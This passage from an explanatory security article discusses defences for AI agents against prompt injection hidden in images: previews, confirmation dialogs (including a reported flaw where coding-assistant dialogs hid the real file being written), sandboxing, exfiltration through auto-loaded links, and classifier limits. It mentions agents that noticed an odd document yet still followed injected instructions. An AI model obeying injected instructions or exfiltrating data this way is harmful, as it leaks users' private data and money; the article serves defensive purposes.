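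A preview suits a person who uploads one photograph and looks at it, but it does little against text whose contrast is too low for people to notice. It also doesn't suit an agent that takes a screenshot every few clicks, because nobody will inspect hundreds of nearly identical pictures. For those agents, the saved pictures are more useful for finding out later why the agent did something.

### Confirmations that describe the real action

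Trail of Bits also recommends that text in an image never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. This works even if nobody noticed the text, as long as the user can tell from the confirmation request that the action is wrong. For example, a user who asked for a summary of a photo will probably refuse to send their calendar to a stranger.

But the confirmation dialog can also show the user something wrong. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports an example that does not involve images, found by the security company Wiz. In several coding assistants, the dialog named a harmless file while the agent was about to write to a sensitive one elsewhere on the computer, so developers approved a change they could not see.

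Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. By July 2026, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but not issued a fix. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability in Claude Code, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision. That argument has some merit when the dialog is accurate, but it is hard to hold users responsible when the dialog omitted the edit's real destination. Wiz advises vendors to work out the real destination before asking for approval and to flag any write outside the project.

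The same principle applies to agents that use screenshots. A request such as "Allow a click at (3000, 1800)?" doesn't show the user what the click will do, and a summary by the model may repeat whatever misled it. The application should build the request from facts it can check for itself, such as the web address, the recipient, the amount and the file's real location. In the invoice example, it could compare the account number with the supplier's number in the company's records and ask only if they differ. That would also reduce the number of requests, which matters because people tend to stop reading requests when they have to approve dozens of routine clicks.

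### Limiting what an agent can do

Trail of Bits considers secure design the strongest defence because it also protects against injected text that arrives by routes other than images. Anthropic's guides recommend running the agent in a virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, giving it no access to sensitive data such as login details, and limiting it to an approved list of websites. They also recommend that a person confirm payments, acceptance of terms and other actions with real consequences. If a task requires a logged-in session, the guides suggest using a separate account with few rights.

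Claude's browser tool leaves script execution, file uploads and access to the page's network activity off until a developer enables them. Google's tool lets developers exclude individual actions. Developers should enforce restrictions in the application's code wherever possible. Anthropic warns that it gives Claude the browser tool's input rules but its service does not enforce them, so the application should check each request itself, for example by refusing web addresses that don't begin with http or https.

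Operators can easily overlook data leaks that don't involve a tool. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, an article on a Taiwanese developer site, points out that a chat window may automatically load images or previews from links in a model's answer. If a link contains private data, loading it sends that data out of the system. Operators should switch automatic loading off or restrict it to approved sites.

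Another approach separates reading from acting. A model without access to tools reads the invoice and returns only a few fields, such as a date, an amount and an account number. Ordinary software checks those fields, and the component that makes payments never receives the image. An instruction in the image then cannot directly trigger a different action. It could still change the amount, so the software needs an independent record to check against. The method also works poorly for open-ended tasks like "book whichever hotel looks nicest", where the agent has to choose its next step based on what it sees.

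The defences differ in how much they rely on matching views:

| Defence | If the views differ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the original upload | Can fail completely | It judges a picture the agent doesn't use |
| Classifier on the agent's own screenshot | Mostly works | It may shrink the picture again |
| Training the model to resist injection | Still applies | It reduces obedience but doesn't prevent it |
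| Preview | Can reveal the difference | People miss faint text and ignore frequent previews |
| Confirmation | Works if the dialog shows the real action | The dialog can be incomplete |
| Limits on data, websites and actions | Works unchanged | Permitted actions can still do harm |

Anthropic adds classifiers that scan what the computer and browser tools return. If they detect a possible injection, they prompt the model to check that the instruction came from the user. This checks something closer to what the agent sees than a scan of the original upload would, but the classifiers may not receive the screenshot at the same resolution as the model. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn the protection off, for instance because no human is present to confirm instructions, but agents running without it most need tight limits on their actions.

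### Whether input checks still add anything

An operator with tight permissions arguably doesn't need to worry about what images contain. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) argues that language models can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that no method can block prompt injections as a class. A detector for one kind of malicious image doesn't stop the others. Fellou followed instructions in text that anyone could see, so making sure the agent saw exactly what the user saw would not have helped. An agent that can't send email, by contrast, can't leak anything by email, whatever the image contains and however the software resizes it. Permissions also produce no false alarms on patterned fabric or old scans, though they block some legitimate requests.

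The argument is sound for actions the agent doesn't need, but weaker for the rest, because many agents are useful only for the dangerous things they can do. An email assistant has to read private messages and send replies, and an assistant that pays invoices has to move money. Harm can also occur without any forbidden action. The medical models that overlooked cancers in tests by Clusmann and colleagues didn't need tools to give a false answer, and no permission system would have corrected it. A moderation service also has to judge the picture itself.

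One kind of input check makes sure the safety classifier and the agent see the same image. It uses a normalized copy of the image, keeps the desktop at a fixed size, and rejects oversized images instead of silently shrinking them. This is worth doing for every agent, since it takes little effort and improves the agent's clicks as well as its security. Confirmations and logs also depend on it, because a person can't sensibly approve or investigate an action if nobody kept the image it was based on.

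Detectors are harder to justify because they need tuning, they flag harmless images, and an informed attacker can evade some of them. An operator could reasonably leave them out for an agent that reads public web pages in an isolated browser with no accounts. They are worth using for an agent that handles strangers' images and also has access to private files or money, even if they miss many attacks, provided that a flag removes permissions for the rest of the task instead of only adding a warning to the model's input. Howard's two assistants had already noticed that the document was odd, and they still completed the extra work.
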